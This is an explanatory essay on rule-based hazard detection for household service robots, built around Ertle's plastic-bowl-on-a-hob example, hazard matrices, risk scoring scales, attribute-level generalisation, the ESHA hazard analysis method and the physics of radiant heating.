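# If-then safety principles for robots: encoding the causes of hazards, and the problem of rules that are too general

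## What a safety principle for a robot is

A safety principle is an if-then rule that a robot uses to recognise a hazard around it and compute how large the risk is. The standard example is a kitchen accident. A household robot has orders to bring the dirty dishes to the sink. Looking for somewhere to put them down, it sets a plastic salad bowl on a flat, empty surface close to the sink. The surface is a ceramic hob, and one of the cooking plates is still hot. Although no part of the robot has failed, the bowl can melt and give off toxic vapour, or it can catch fire, and in the worst case the house burns and people die.

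*Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots* (Ertle, 2013), a doctoral dissertation on service robots that fetch, tidy and clean in ordinary homes, describes this scenario. Ertle had worked with Holger Voos and Dirk Söffker since about 2010 on a remedy, which was to give the robot rules about which combinations of things are dangerous. The rule for the hob is roughly "plastic close to a strong heat source is dangerous". This is crude physics, because some plastics stand heat well and most hobs are cold for most of the day. Ertle knew this but preferred the crude rule, at least as a first version.

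### Why collision safety does not cover the hob

Most research on robot safety at the time dealt with collisions. Ertle's survey of it covers soft coverings, lightweight arms, springs in the joints, controllers that slow the arm as a person comes near, and "danger indices", which are numbers that rise with the robot's speed, closeness and inertia and are used to steer the arm away from people. All of these make the robot less likely to strike someone, or soften the blow. But a robot could satisfy all of them and still lower the salad bowl onto the hob, at a centimetre a second in an empty kitchen. Ertle adds that the makers of a light, weak robot may wrongly conclude that it is safe because it cannot hurt anyone by hitting them.

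Voos and Ertle, in *Online Risk Assessment for Safe Autonomous Mobile Robots*, had made a similar point with a robot that delivers medicine in a yellow box. The robot can bring the wrong yellow box no matter how slowly it drives. They observed that the safety standards for industrial robots aimed mainly at reducing collision energy, and that no standard yet covered mobile robots directly. In the abstract of his dissertation, Ertle claims that neither research nor the standards had addressed dangers from interacting objects, but he acknowledges in a later chapter that the draft standard for personal care robots already mentions hazardous objects.

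If a bowl burns on a hob at home, the person responsible is normally its owner or whoever has the owner's permission to use it. Ertle proposes that a robot takes over responsibility for an object when it starts to handle it. This proposal, which is not a legal claim, changes what engineers count as part of the robot when they look for dangers. A bowl in the gripper is included, so they have to consider how the bowl might damage the kitchen as well as how the arm might hurt a person. Ertle admits that he cannot say in general when this responsibility ends. For a knife, it ends when the robot shuts the cutlery drawer, but he leaves the question open for a candle full of hot wax or a hob that the robot has just used.

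### What a hazard consists of

Ertle takes the concept of a hazard from the safety engineer Clifton Ericson. A hazard is a condition that can turn into an accident, so the two are the same thing at different stages. Every hazard has three components and disappears if any one is missing. The hazardous element is the source of the harm, typically some form of energy. The initiating mechanism is the event that releases it. The target is the person or thing harmed. With a factory robot, the hazardous element is the energy of the moving arm, the initiating mechanism is a worker stepping into the path of a fast movement, and the target is the worker. Each of the usual protections removes one component. A speed limit removes the energy, a cage keeps the worker out, and a sensor that slows or stops the arm when someone enters removes the initiating mechanism.

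In the kitchen, the heat of the cooking plate is the hazardous element, placing the bowl is the initiating mechanism, and the residents are the target. The household needs the heat and the residents live there, so the initiating mechanism is what the robot must prevent. To do that, it has to distinguish the placement that starts a fire from the hundreds of others it makes in a day, which it cannot do with a speed or contact sensor.

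Ertle uses the same three components to classify the hazards that a service robot can cause. The energy can come from the robot, a person or a nearby object, and any of the three can release it, which makes nine combinations. Ertle excludes the four that don't involve the robot. He also excludes harm to the robot itself, since that concerns the protection of the machine, so the target in the remaining five classes is always a person or an object.

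| Class of hazard cause | Who or what supplies the energy | Who or what releases it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-originated and robot-initiated | The robot | The robot | The arm hits someone, or the robot swings a knife that it is carrying |
| Robot-originated and human-caused | The robot | A person | A user accidentally showers a robot that is cleaning the bathroom and gets an electric shock |
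| Robot-originated and object-caused | The robot | An object nearby | The field of an induction cooker disturbs the electronics and the robot makes a wrong movement |
| Human-originated and robot-caused | A person, or something a person controls | The robot | A robot crossing guard sends a pedestrian out in front of a car |
| Object-originated and robot-caused | An object nearby | The robot | The robot puts a plastic bowl on a hot hob |

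The hob falls in the last class, because the heat comes from the hob and the robot's action lets it do damage. Nearly all the earlier research that Ertle reviews treats the robot as the source of the energy. He counts research on tools, such as experiments in which a robot drove a knife and a screwdriver into pig tissue, as a partial exception. He calls the danger from interacting objects an object interaction hazard, and he designed safety principles for this kind of hazard.

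The classes are less distinct than the table suggests. A handled object counts as part of the robot, so the class depends on which of the two objects the robot is holding. In another of Ertle's scenarios, the robot picks up a plugged-in hairdryer beside a full basin, and somebody may die of an electric shock if it slips from the gripper. By his definitions this hazard belongs in the first class, because the live hairdryer is part of the robot. In a third scenario, the robot waters a plant while a power plug lies in the pot. This hazard belongs in the last class, because the robot holds only water, yet in both scenarios the danger comes from water meeting mains electricity. One could also object that a burning bowl feeds the fire with its own energy. The classes help engineers check that they have looked everywhere for hazards, but to see which accidents resemble each other, engineers have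 to look at the properties of the objects.

### The two parts of the rule

A rule about objects needs something to work on, and this is the robot's internal picture of where it is and what it is doing. Söffker's Situation-Operator-Model, the framework underneath all this work, describes the world as a chain of snapshots and of the changes that lead from one to the next. A snapshot is a situation. It contains whatever currently matters to the robot, and each item in it is a characteristic, for instance a distance, a recognised object, the robot's speed or its present goal. Voos and Ertle write the situation at time step *k* as the set

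S(k) = {C₁(k), C₂(k), …, Cₙ(k)},

where the number *n* of characteristics can itself change as some facts gain relevance for the robot and others lose it.

Before it acts, the robot can compute the situation that an action would produce and check it in the same way as a situation it perceives. Only situations count as risky, so putting down a bowl is not risky in itself, but a situation with the bowl on the hob is.

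Besides characteristics, the rule needs attributes, which are properties that the robot's database stores for each kind of object. The camera system recognises a salad bowl and a hob, and the database lists the bowl as "plastic" and the hob as a "strong heat source". A steel bowl of the same shape would lack the "plastic" attribute, so the rule would not apply to it.

Risk combines how likely an accident is with how severe it would be. Ertle, Voos and Söffker, in *Development of Safe Autonomous Mobile Service Robots using an Active Integrated Approach*, put both on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply them:

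risk = severity of the accident × probability of the accident.

A severity of 1 stands for the worst possible accident, and a probability of 1 means that the accident is already happening.

With these terms the rule for the hob takes the following form:

- **If** the robot is handling an object with the attribute "plastic", and the same situation contains an object with the attribute "strong heat source",
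- **then** a risk of toxic vapour or fire exists, and its value is the likelihood of that accident times its severity, computed from the facts of the situation.

The first part is the condition and the second is the risk function. Ertle calls them the "premise" and the "conclusion". In plain words, he formally defines a safety principle as a rule that produces a numerical statement of risk about a situation while the robot is operating. Each rule concerns one particular hazard, though that hazard may come about in more than one way. The condition detects whether the hazard is present in principle, and so whether the rule applies. If the rule applies, the risk function then evaluates the situation in detail and returns a value, using instructions and parameters that the engineers have fixed beforehand.

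For the hazard "plastic close to a strong heat source", the condition in this design becomes true as soon as both objects occur in one situation, even at opposite ends of the kitchen. Only the risk function takes distance into account. Ertle and colleagues suggest a very simple one, in which a plastic object touching a hot stove melts, the same object 50 centimetres away is safe, and the risk falls linearly in between. The rule can therefore apply and still return a risk of zero. It returns a number, never an order such as "stop", so the robot's planner decides what to do.

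Ertle's general formula pairs an attribute of the object in the gripper with an attribute of an object in the surroundings. When a robot carries a hot pan towards a plastic tray, the same two attributes are present, but the hot object is now the one in the gripper. Read literally, the rule above would not apply, and the engineers would need either a second rule or a condition that accepts the attributes in either order.

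Such a rule can fail in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the rule triggers but there is no risk, as with a bowl on a hob that is cold and stays cold. A missed alarm occurs when a hazard is present but no rule triggers, for instance because nobody recorded that the bowl is plastic. False alarms usually come from over-generalisation, where a rule's condition covers cases without the hazard it was written for. For example, "plastic" includes materials that withstand heat. Ertle and colleagues acknowledge that their principle about plastic and heat does not always hold, but they defend it as right for a cautious safety concept, to which engineers can add exceptions as they learn of them.

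### Where the idea came from

Ertle traces the practice of putting a separate checker beside a planner to the "safety bag", a railway system that Klein described in 1991. The system routed rolling stock through a station's shunting yards, where other wagons may already be standing on a stretch of track or a switch may let another train onto it. One expert system proposed routes. A second, running in parallel, checked each route against if-then rules taken from the station's safety regulations and then approved or vetoed it.

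Fox and Das, who worked on decision support in medicine, found the safety bag too narrow. Its rules stated what the regulations required but not why, so the system could not detect when a rule was inappropriate, and the rules were useful only on a railway. In 2000 they proposed a "guardian agent", a program that watches for hazards while another program does the main work. It follows a general protocol meant to suit hospitals, trains and aircraft alike. When the agent detects an unsafe state, it searches for a known remedy. It may carry out the remedy on its own if no hazardous outcome is possible, and otherwise it needs authorisation. The protocol depends on the notion of "safe", which their logic treats as all or nothing. Ertle objects that they never make clear how a state comes to count as safe.

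In a 2008 paper on autonomous vehicles, Wardziński argued against treating safety as all-or-nothing. When two dangers arise together, a system that classifies actions only as "safe" or "unsafe" may rate every available action as unsafe, leaving it no way to choose. He wanted the vehicle to estimate, before each action, where it is on a scale from perfectly safe to an accident. He called this dynamic risk assessment. Ertle adopted it as his basic approach but noted that Wardziński does not explain in detail where the estimates come from.

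Seward and colleagues came closer to an answer with LUCIE, a robotic excavator. They used a fault tree, a diagram that links observations such as the tilt of the ground and the speed of the machine to the probability that it topples over. They multiplied this probability by the severity of the accident and weighed the result against the benefit of the action. Ertle objects that the design has no preliminary test of whether the hazard is present, since the trees were built into particular movements of the excavator. An excavator may not need such a test, because it can always topple when it digs. A household robot meets heat, water, electricity and sharp edges in changing combinations, so it first has to find out which hazards are present, and the condition of a safety principle serves this purpose.

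### Why engineers write the first rules by hand

A robot could in principle acquire such knowledge from experience. Ertle calls this a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because a robot that starts out knowing nothing can only learn to avoid a hazard by encountering it, possibly several times. Over the years it might come to behave safely on average, but some fires would happen in the meantime.

His other reason is that even if a robot had learned an adequate notion of safety, its makers might find it hard to inspect. An engineer can read, debug and test a written rule, and transfer it to another robot. Manufacturers also have to declare that their product conforms to the relevant standards, and they often support the declaration with documents showing what they did about each danger. A list of written rules fits this procedure well.

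*Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects*, by Ertle, Gamrad and colleagues, argues that traditional methods fall short for autonomous systems because developers cannot analyse these systems completely in advance. For the same reason, developers cannot write a complete list of rules in advance. The rules refer to attributes, so the rule about heat will cover a plastic jug nobody had thought of once the jug's attribute is in the database. This helps with new objects but hardly at all with new hazards. No rule about plastic and heat will stop a robot from mixing two cleaning agents that give off a poisonous gas. Ertle accepts this gap and offers the hand-written rules as a starting set, enough to bring the risk as low as is reasonably practicable on the first day. Updates from the manufacturer, and some learning, would have to extend them.

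The dilemma about learning applies to a robot that learns by trial and error in a real home, but much less to one that learns from people who show it what to do. Ertle tried the second approach in the same dissertation, with demonstrations of safe ironing and safe stacking, and he wanted engineers to examine the resulting risk model again before the robot used it. The need for inspection is therefore a stronger reason for written rules than the fear that a robot would have to cause accidents in order to learn.

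## Finding hazardous combinations and stating their causes as conditions

A hand-written starting set of rules is only as good as the search for hazards behind it, so Ertle sets out a search procedure that depends less on which accidents the engineers happen to think of. The engineers compare every object the robot may pick up with every object it may come across, describe what could go wrong with each dangerous pair, and score how bad it would be. Then they work out why the pair is dangerous and use that cause as the condition of a safety principle.

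Finding hazardous combinations is part of what safety engineers call an operating hazards analysis, a study of the dangers that arise while a system is in use. Engineers usually do this analysis late in the design, when they know where the system will work. They can look for the dangers of a moving arm much earlier, since every robot with an arm has them, but the objects a robot might bring together depend on the home.

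### The hazard matrix

Safety engineers usually list hazards line by line on a worksheet. Ertle begins with a matrix instead, because the number of pairs of objects grows with the square of the number of objects, which makes a list impractical. Each column is an object the robot is allowed to grasp, and each row is an object that might be in its surroundings. The matrix leaves out pairs in which the robot handles neither object, because Ertle holds the robot responsible only for what it handles. For example, an electric heater against a curtain is a fire risk, but the engineers can leave that pair out if the robot isn't allowed to touch either object.

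Every cell starts with a cross for "hazardous", and the engineers remove the cross wherever they can find no dangerous interaction. This is more cautious than starting with an empty matrix, because a cell that somebody skips stays marked as hazardous instead of looking safe. Engineers can still miss hazards, because they clear a cell when they can't think of an accident, which doesn't prove that none is possible.

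Ertle's sample matrix has a column for each of nine graspable objects and a row for each of fifteen objects in the surroundings, and 30 of its 135 cells keep their cross. The kitchen stove has a cross in every column, the hairdryer has five and the power plug four, while the rows for the fork, the spoon and the plate are empty. Eight of the nine graspable objects also have a row of their own, so the engineers consider a hairdryer carried towards a bathtub separately from a watering can carried towards a hairdryer. They would also find the hazard of carrying the hot pan towards a plastic tray, which a condition written only for carrying the tray towards the pan would miss.

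A real home contains far more objects than this. A hypothetical home with 40 graspable objects and 60 objects in the surroundings would give 2,400 cells. Checking them at one minute per cell would take a team 40 hours. Ertle suggests sorting the objects into categories and checking the matrix category by category. A team that judged a whole pair of categories safe at once would save most of that time, but it might overlook an unusual member of a category. For example, it might judge toiletries safe near candles and forget that hairspray is flammable.

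### The worksheet

The crosses that remain go into a worksheet, where the engineers describe each hazard in ordinary language, name the accident and state the cause. Ertle works out three of the pairs in his matrix:

| Object in the gripper | Object nearby | What can happen | Accident | Hazard cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad bowl | Kitchen stove | The bowl melts on a hot cooking plate | Toxic vapour | Plastic too close to a strong heat source |
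| Salad bowl | Kitchen stove | The bowl starts to burn on a hot cooking plate | House fire | Plastic too close to, or on top of, a strong heat source |
| Watering can | Power plug | The plug lies in a puddle | Electric shock, short circuit, corroded contacts or hydrogen | Liquid wets an electrical device with a critical voltage |
| Coffee mug | Person | Hot coffee spills from a carelessly handled mug | Scalding | A vessel can contain hot liquid, which can scald people and animals |

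The salad bowl has two entries because it gives off vapour and catches fire under different conditions, and the engineers may have to model the two accidents differently. The puddle has four accidents for the same reason. Each accident gets a number that refers to the safety measure against it, so an inspector can later trace every rule back to the hazard it controls.

The rules come from the last column. The entry for the watering can refers only to liquid and voltage, not to cans or plugs, so it also covers the hairdryer beside the basin. The entry for the mug refers to a vessel that *can* contain hot liquid. The engineers don't know whether a given mug will be full, so they treat every mug as if it might be.

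The wording of a cause also determines which hazards the rule will miss. In Ertle's account of the stove, the dishes may include a wooden cutting board, and his matrix has a cross for the cutting board and the stove. A rule about plastic would never apply to that combination. "Plastic" suits the toxic vapour, but "burnable" would be a better word for the fire, and Ertle uses it in an informal version of the rule: "Never put something burnable too close to a potential heat source". With "plastic" as the cause of both accidents, the condition is too wide, because some plastics withstand heat, and also too narrow, because other materials burn.

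### Scoring the hazards

Before writing any rules, the team estimates which hazards need one. A precise calculation for every entry would take too long, and Ericson's experience is that rough categories usually lead to decisions of comparable quality. Ertle uses two scales adapted from a 2008 work by Proske. The first is for the likelihood of the accident:

| Likelihood | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
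| Very likely | Over 85% | 16 |
| Highly likely | 50–85% | 12 |
| Fairly likely | 21–49% | 8 |
| Unlikely | 1–20% | 4 |
| Very unlikely | Under 1% | 2 |
| Almost incredible | Under 0.01% | 1 |

The other scale is for the consequences:

| Consequence | What it means | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster or catastrophe | One or more deaths | 1,000 |
| Major accident | Permanent injury | 100 |
| Average accident | Severe injury that heals, or severe damage to goods | 20 |
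| Minor accident | First aid, or minor damage to goods | 3 |
| Negligible | No consequences worth mentioning | 1 |

The team multiplies the two scores. If the product is above 1,000, the risk is not acceptable and the team must reduce it. If the product is between 101 and 1,000, the risk is "not desired" and the team must reduce it at least as far as is reasonably practicable. A risk that scores from 21 to 100 is acceptable, and one that scores below 20 is negligible.

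Ertle rates toxic vapour as fairly likely once a plastic object comes close to a hot cooking plate. People can open a window or leave the room, but the vapour may damage their lungs permanently, so he counts it as a major accident. The score is 8 × 100 = 800, which is not desired. He rates a house fire as unlikely but potentially fatal, which gives 4 × 1,000 = 4,000, far above the limit. He concludes that both hazards need a safety measure.

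Ertle's scale gives severity much more weight than likelihood, so its scores do not estimate average damage. From the top of the likelihood scale to the bottom, the score falls by a factor of 16, while the probability falls by a factor of more than 8,000. The fire scores five times as much as the vapour. If the team multiplied the consequence scores by the probabilities themselves, the vapour would score between 21 and 49 and the fire between 10 and 200, so the fire might well rank lower. Any hazard that could kill somebody scores at least 2,000 unless the team puts its probability below 0.01 per cent, and even then it scores 1,000, which is still not desired.

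This caution seems right for a first screening, because omitting a rule against a fatal accident is worse than writing an unnecessary one. But near the limit, a single rating can change the verdict. A team that rated the toxic vapour "highly likely" would score it 1,200 and find the risk unacceptable. The scales also don't specify what the probability refers to, so two careful teams could score the same bowl very differently. The probability could be that of an accident each time the robot puts down a bowl, on any given day, or once the bowl is already beside a hot plate. Ertle uses the last of these for the vapour, so his score doesn't reflect how rarely bowls end up there.

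The engineers use these numbers to decide where to spend their time. The robot never uses them and computes its own risk values during operation.

### From objects to attributes

To find out what a condition should refer to, Ertle considers whether changing one property of an object would remove the hazard. If it would, and the object otherwise stays what it was, that property is the cause and the condition should name it. A plastic salad bowl on a hot stove can melt and give off toxic vapour, but a metal one won't, so the condition should name the plastic. A showroom stove without a power connection can't melt anything, so the condition should also name the heat. "Salad bowl on stove" therefore becomes "plastic near a strong heat source".

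In this step, the engineers generalize by induction from a few cases to every plastic object and every strong heat source. The general statement can be false and the resulting rule too strict, but Ertle accepts this for the sake of caution.

He also gives the step a symbolic form. Let *g* be the object in the gripper and *e* an object in the environment. A rule about two particular objects is

(g ∧ e) → risk,

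where ∧ means "and". The robot's database describes each object by a set of attributes, so that g = {a₁, a₂, …} and e = {b₁, b₂, …}. Replacing the objects by the attributes that matter gives the general form of a safety principle:

((a₁ ∨ a₂ ∨ …) ∧ (b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ …)) → risk,

where ∨ means "or". In words, if the object in the gripper has at least one of the attributes on the first list, and an object nearby has at least one of those on the second, then this particular risk exists. For the stove, the first list may contain only "plastic" and the second only "strong heat source".

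Some hazards depend on one particular kind of object, or the engineers see no sensible attribute to blame. In that case they leave the object in the rule and generalise only the other side:

((a₁ ∨ a₂ ∨ …) ∧ e) → risk, or (g ∧ (b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ …)) → risk.

Many metal objects can cause sparks in a microwave oven. An attribute such as "produces microwaves" would apply to hardly anything else in the house, so the engineers lose little by naming the oven itself in the rule. However, the rule won't cover a new appliance with the same hazard until somebody notices the hazard and extends the rule.

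For the matrix with 2,400 cells, the robot would need far fewer rules if they referred to attributes instead of pairs of objects. If the same share of cells kept their crosses as in Ertle's sample, the engineers would need more than 500 rules about pairs. If 15 of the 40 graspable objects are plastic and 4 of the 60 objects in the surroundings are strong heat sources, a single rule about plastic objects and strong heat sources replaces 60 of those rules. Perhaps fifteen such rules would cover most of the crosses, with a few rules about particular objects for the rest. These numbers are made up, and a home with more unusual objects would need more rules.

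Engineers still have to go through the matrix once, because they need to see the dangerous pairs before they can find out what the pairs have in common. They also have to label the objects. With 15 attributes and 100 objects, that takes 1,500 decisions, most of them trivial, and Ertle recommends software to help assign the labels. The rules save work later, when each new object needs only its labels.

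### Choosing the level of an attribute

Engineers can describe the same bowl as polypropylene, as a thermoplastic (a plastic that softens when heated) or simply as plastic. They can describe the object under it as a hot plate, a strong heat source or a potential heat source. A rule with more general terms covers more objects and needs less information. If a rule uses the term "polypropylene", somebody has to find out what every bowl in the house is made of, because a camera can't detect it. The term "hot plate" requires the robot to measure a temperature or read an indicator lamp. With "plastic" and "potential heat source", the robot only has to recognise a bowl and a stove.

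Ertle points out that plastics can be classified by chemical type, behaviour under heat or manufacturing process. The manufacturing process is useless for a rule about stoves. Behaviour under heat seems much more useful, but the right level of generality depends on the accident as well as the material. Thermosetting plastics don't melt, but they can still char and give off fumes, so a rule limited to thermoplastics would cover melting and miss some of the fumes.

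In his worksheet he lists "plastic", "polypropylene" and "thermoplastic", along with three similar labels for the heat source. If the engineers join such labels with "or", the most general one determines what the rule covers, because everything made of polypropylene is also plastic. The narrower labels matter only when the database is incomplete, for example if someone entered "polypropylene" for a jug and forgot "plastic". They are an easy way to guard against a missed alarm, but they don't make the rule more precise.

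Objects made of several materials cause more trouble. A frying pan has a metal body and often a plastic handle. If the whole pan is labelled "plastic", the rule forbids the robot from putting it on the stove, even though it belongs there. If it is labelled "metal", no rule applies when the handle hangs over the next cooking plate. Ertle thinks describing every part separately would take enormous effort for complicated objects. He would stop at a certain level of detail and give the whole object the most prominent attributes of its parts. His example is a remote control, which for its user is a plastic box with buttons, while a technician also has to know about the circuits inside. For a safety rule, though, the prominent attribute may be the wrong one. A remote control usually contains batteries, which can burst in a fire, but nobody would think of them on seeing a plastic box. Engineers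 would do better to give the whole object the most dangerous attributes of its parts, even if these are hard to see.

Giving a new object an existing label is quick, but the team has to check that the rule still makes sense. For example, Ertle counts silicone as a plastic, but a silicone baking mould is meant to go into a hot oven, so labelling it "plastic" triggers a rule that is wrong for it. The engineers can then rewrite the rule to fit both old and new objects, or split the attribute, for instance into plastics that withstand heat and those that do not. If they split it, they have to reclassify every plastic object already in the database.

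They should also check every other rule that uses the label, since one attribute can occur in many conditions. Ertle has them record the intended scope of each principle. Without that record, a later engineer can't tell whether the rule was meant to cover baking moulds.

### What a matrix of pairs leaves out

Some hazards arise only when three things are combined. A chair under an open window is harmless in most homes, a chair near a toddler is harmless too, and the toddler can't reach the window without the chair. When the robot pushes the chair under the window, it creates a danger that the matrix misses because each cell pairs only two things. The symbolic form could easily take a third attribute joined by "and", but such hazards are hard to find. With 40 graspable objects and every possible pair among the 60 others, the engineers would have to check 70,800 combinations instead of 2,400.

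Often two of the three factors are enough to justify a rule. A hairdryer that falls into a basin kills somebody only if the person is touching the water or something connected to it. A rule about electrical devices and water leaves out the person and still covers the accident, but it also triggers alarms in empty bathrooms. Ertle also allows engineers to treat the surroundings as an object with its own attributes, such as "wet" for a bathroom. This lets rules include some third factors, but it wouldn't help with the chair, because most rooms have a window and toddlers walk about.

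Objects that nobody listed have no row or column in the matrix. Under the procedure, the engineers return to the matrix whenever a test or later use reveals a new object, or a new hazard between known ones. In the invented household, one new object that the robot can also grasp adds 101 cells. Until somebody adds it, the robot has no attributes for the object, so no condition that refers to attributes can become true for it. Nothing records the missed alarm, and the household may learn of it only through an accident. Ertle sets aside a related problem by assuming a recognition system that identifies all the objects present quickly enough.

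Another difficulty is that a condition applies to the situation at a single moment, but the hazard may arise later. Suppose the robot puts the plastic bowl on a cold stove at three o'clock and the owner turns on the wrong plate at six. A condition with "hot plate" would be false at three o'clock. The robot can predict the results of its own actions, but not what the owner will do three hours later. A condition with "potential heat source" would be true at three o'clock, while the robot is still holding the bowl and can put it somewhere else. Some of what looks like over-generalisation therefore helps the robot avoid hazards it can't predict.

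A general attribute can't replace every fact about time. One of Ertle's examples of a hazard is a robot that turns on the stove and doesn't turn it off after use. The objects and their attributes are the same in the first minute as in the fortieth. Since a situation can contain any kind of information, the robot could store how long the stove has been on, and a rule could use that duration. But engineers who compare objects two at a time are unlikely to think of including it.

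### Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis

The problem of the unlisted object also came up at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, where Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues tried to analyse the design of a robot waiter (*Environmental Hazard Analysis*, 2014). The robot was to take orders in a café and fetch drinks from the bar. In six sessions between April and June 2011, the team used SHARD, a method from the University of York for finding hazards in software. Analysts apply a set of short prompts, called guide words, to each part of a system in turn, and consider what would happen if a function was missing, occurred when nobody wanted it, came too early or too late, or was obviously or subtly wrong. Because a complete analysis takes a great deal of time, the team analysed only enough of the waiter's design to demonstrate the method.

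The guide words worked well for faults inside the robot, such as an arm that drives into the bar or a gripper that lets a cup slip. But the team's discussion kept turning to the robot's surroundings. A robot that crosses the room too fast does little harm if it hits a chair but may badly hurt a child, and nothing in the guide words prompted the analysts to think of children. Outside the robot, their analysis included only the people and objects that the job required, such as customers, cups and tables. Dogramadzi and colleagues report a similar gap in the published analysis of a robot that helps people to stand up and walk. They warn that guide words that look complete may lead a manufacturer to believe that its hazard assessment is complete too.

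They therefore distinguish the tasks that a robot performs to fulfil its purpose from everything else that it has to cope with in order to exist safely in a place. They call the second kind "non-mission" tasks and suspect that these make up the larger part of what an autonomous robot must be able to do. Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, or ESHA, is their method for finding the encounters that these tasks have to deal with. Its guide words describe the surroundings and fall into three groups:

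- **Environmental features** are areas, floor surfaces, fixed features such as walls and doors, and conditions such as light and temperature, with a heading for anything else.
- **Obstacles and simple objects** are sorted by shape into points, lines, surfaces and volumes, and volumes also by whether they move or can be moved.
- **Agents** are automatic machines, other robots, animals and people.

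Everything a robot can perceive should fit under one of these headings, whereas a list of things by name would never end. For each thing they find, the analysts write down how the robot interacts with it, how that interaction could fail, what would happen as a result, and what measure would help.

ESHA and the hazard matrix find different hazards. The list from one ESHA trial, for a robot that guides elderly people through a care home, includes wet floors, fire sprinklers, leaking gas, loose beads and people on stretchers. An engineer filling a matrix with kitchenware would probably think of few of these. The list also includes cookers, but as point obstacles that give off chemicals or smells. An analyst who considers how the robot itself interacts with a cooker has no particular reason to imagine a plastic bowl on top of it. The two methods would work well together, because engineers could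 use ESHA to find the rows of the matrix and then check those rows against whatever the robot can carry.

Such a combination still doesn't specify when events happen. SHARD has the prompts "early" and "late", and HAZOP, an older method from the chemical industry, adds "before" and "after". Applying these prompts to a cell of the matrix would lead an engineer to consider what happens if the owner turns on the stove after the robot has put down the bowl. ESHA's headings have no equivalent.

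The evidence for ESHA comes from small trials. At a workshop in September 2011, four people used it on the robot waiter for less than two hours. They found many hazards, including broken glass on the floor and a doorstep that could make the robot fall onto somebody, but they needed help from the method's inventors and left one column of the worksheet unused. Another group, working on a search-and-rescue robot, came up with burning rooms and sheer drops, and also with an explosive bolt to anchor the robot at the edge of a drop. Dogramadzi and colleagues concede that nobody involved in the rescue study knew enough about rescue work to judge whether the list included the important hazards. One master's student did most of the care-home study from imagination, without surveying a care home.

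These trials show that people can use the guide words and that the words make them think of things they might otherwise have ignored. They don't show how many hazards a team would still miss, because none was a complete analysis and none compared its results with a known list of accidents. The same is true of Ertle's matrix, which he illustrates with a sample and three worked pairs. Dogramadzi and colleagues expect analysis by hand to be enough only for fairly simple robots with few tasks in predictable places. They think other robots will have to identify new features of their surroundings themselves, perhaps using the ESHA headings stored in their knowledge bases.

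In a later paper, *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), one of whom co-invented the method, admit that the guide words are informal and that nobody has proved they cover everything. For instance, the classes of shape come from an intuition about how objects appear to a camera. Participants in later workshops mostly liked the method, but few of them worked in safety. The number of combinations to consider may limit its use in practice.

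Harper and Caleb-Solly propose to remedy this by deriving the headings from an ontology, a formal classification of the kinds of things that exist and the relations between them. Its categories should not overlap or leave anything out, and it should cover parts and wholes, events and causes. This could help with the frying pan and its handle, and perhaps with hazards that develop over time. None of the existing ontologies they examined had all the properties they wanted, so they plan to adapt one.

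Harper and Caleb-Solly's aim is partly legal. British law requires a manufacturer to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and a manufacturer is in a stronger position if it can show objectively that its engineers considered every category of thing the robot might meet. Harper and Caleb-Solly don't claim that this would identify every instance within a category. Even with a perfect set of categories, the engineers would still have to think of specific items, such as hairspray, themselves.

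## Computing the risk: simple rules and precise models

Engineers can base a safety principle's risk function on the physics of the accident or on a rough rule. The physics of plastic near a hot plate is well known, and Ertle writes down part of it before choosing the rough rule. He prefers the rule mainly because it needs less information, and a robot's information is often missing or wrong.

### The physics of a bowl near a hot plate

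Every object gives off heat as radiation, and the amount rises steeply with its temperature. An ideal radiator, or black body, emits

E = σT⁴

watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A real surface emits only a fraction of this, called its emissivity, ε. For the heat that flows from the cooking plate (1) to the bowl (2), Ertle gives

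Q̇₁₂ = e₁₂ · ε₁ · ε₂ · σ · (T₁⁴ − T₂⁴),

where the factor e₁₂ depends on the shape and position of the two objects. His bowl consists of polypropylene, which melts at 130 °C and catches fire without any flame or spark at 350 °C. A ceramic hob can reach almost 600 °C.

As an invented example, suppose a plate 18 centimetres across is at 500 °C, both surfaces have an emissivity of 0.9, and a quarter of the plate's radiation falls on the bowl. By this equation, the bowl absorbs about 100 watts. If it weighs 150 grams, it needs roughly 31,000 joules to warm from 20 °C to 130 °C, so it would start to melt after about five minutes if the heat spread evenly and none escaped. A robot that could calculate this could carry the bowl past a hot plate without raising an alarm, or set it down on a cold hob.

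The accuracy of the result depends on the inputs. If half of the radiation fell on the bowl instead of a quarter, the bowl would melt in half the time. An error of 39 degrees in the plate's temperature, which is 5 per cent of its absolute temperature, changes its radiation by about a fifth.

The temperature is also hard to measure accurately. An infrared sensor measures radiation and calculates the temperature from an assumed emissivity. If the sensor is set for a dull surface with an emissivity of 0.95, it would report about 220 °C for a shinier surface that has an emissivity of 0.5 and is actually at 300 °C. *Investigation of Residential Cooktop Ignition Prevention Technologies*, from the American standards institute NIST, has a separate section on measuring the emissivity of a pan's surface.

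Ertle's equation covers only part of the accident. A bowl standing on the plate also takes up heat by direct contact, which needs a separate calculation. Whether it then burns also depends on the air. Martinka, Balog and colleagues studied how temperature, air flow, oxygen and incoming heat together affect the time polypropylene takes to ignite, and a cooker hood changes at least the air flow. *Exploring the thermal characteristics, ignitions and heat release of oils* tested a pizza box, a pot holder, a roll of paper towels and some polyethylene bags on electric hobs. It estimated that such items ignite with a likelihood of 0.80, after 378 ± 228 seconds. Some of that spread must come from differences between the four items, and a household robot would handle many more kinds of item.

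Ertle's alternative is to assume that the plate is hot and keep plastic away from it. He thinks most people act like this by intuition. The two approaches require very different information:

| What the robot has to know | Precise model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | That it holds a bowl and that a hob is nearby | The same |
| Material | The kind of plastic, with its melting and ignition temperatures | The label "plastic" |
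| Heat | The temperatures of the plate and the bowl | Nothing, because the rule assumes a hot plate |
| Surfaces | The emissivity of each | Nothing |
| Geometry | Distance, shapes and angle | Distance |
| Time | How long the bowl has been there | Nothing |

Some inputs to the precise model are constants that an engineer can look up once, such as the melting point of polypropylene. The temperatures, geometry and time all change while the robot is working, so it has to keep measuring them.

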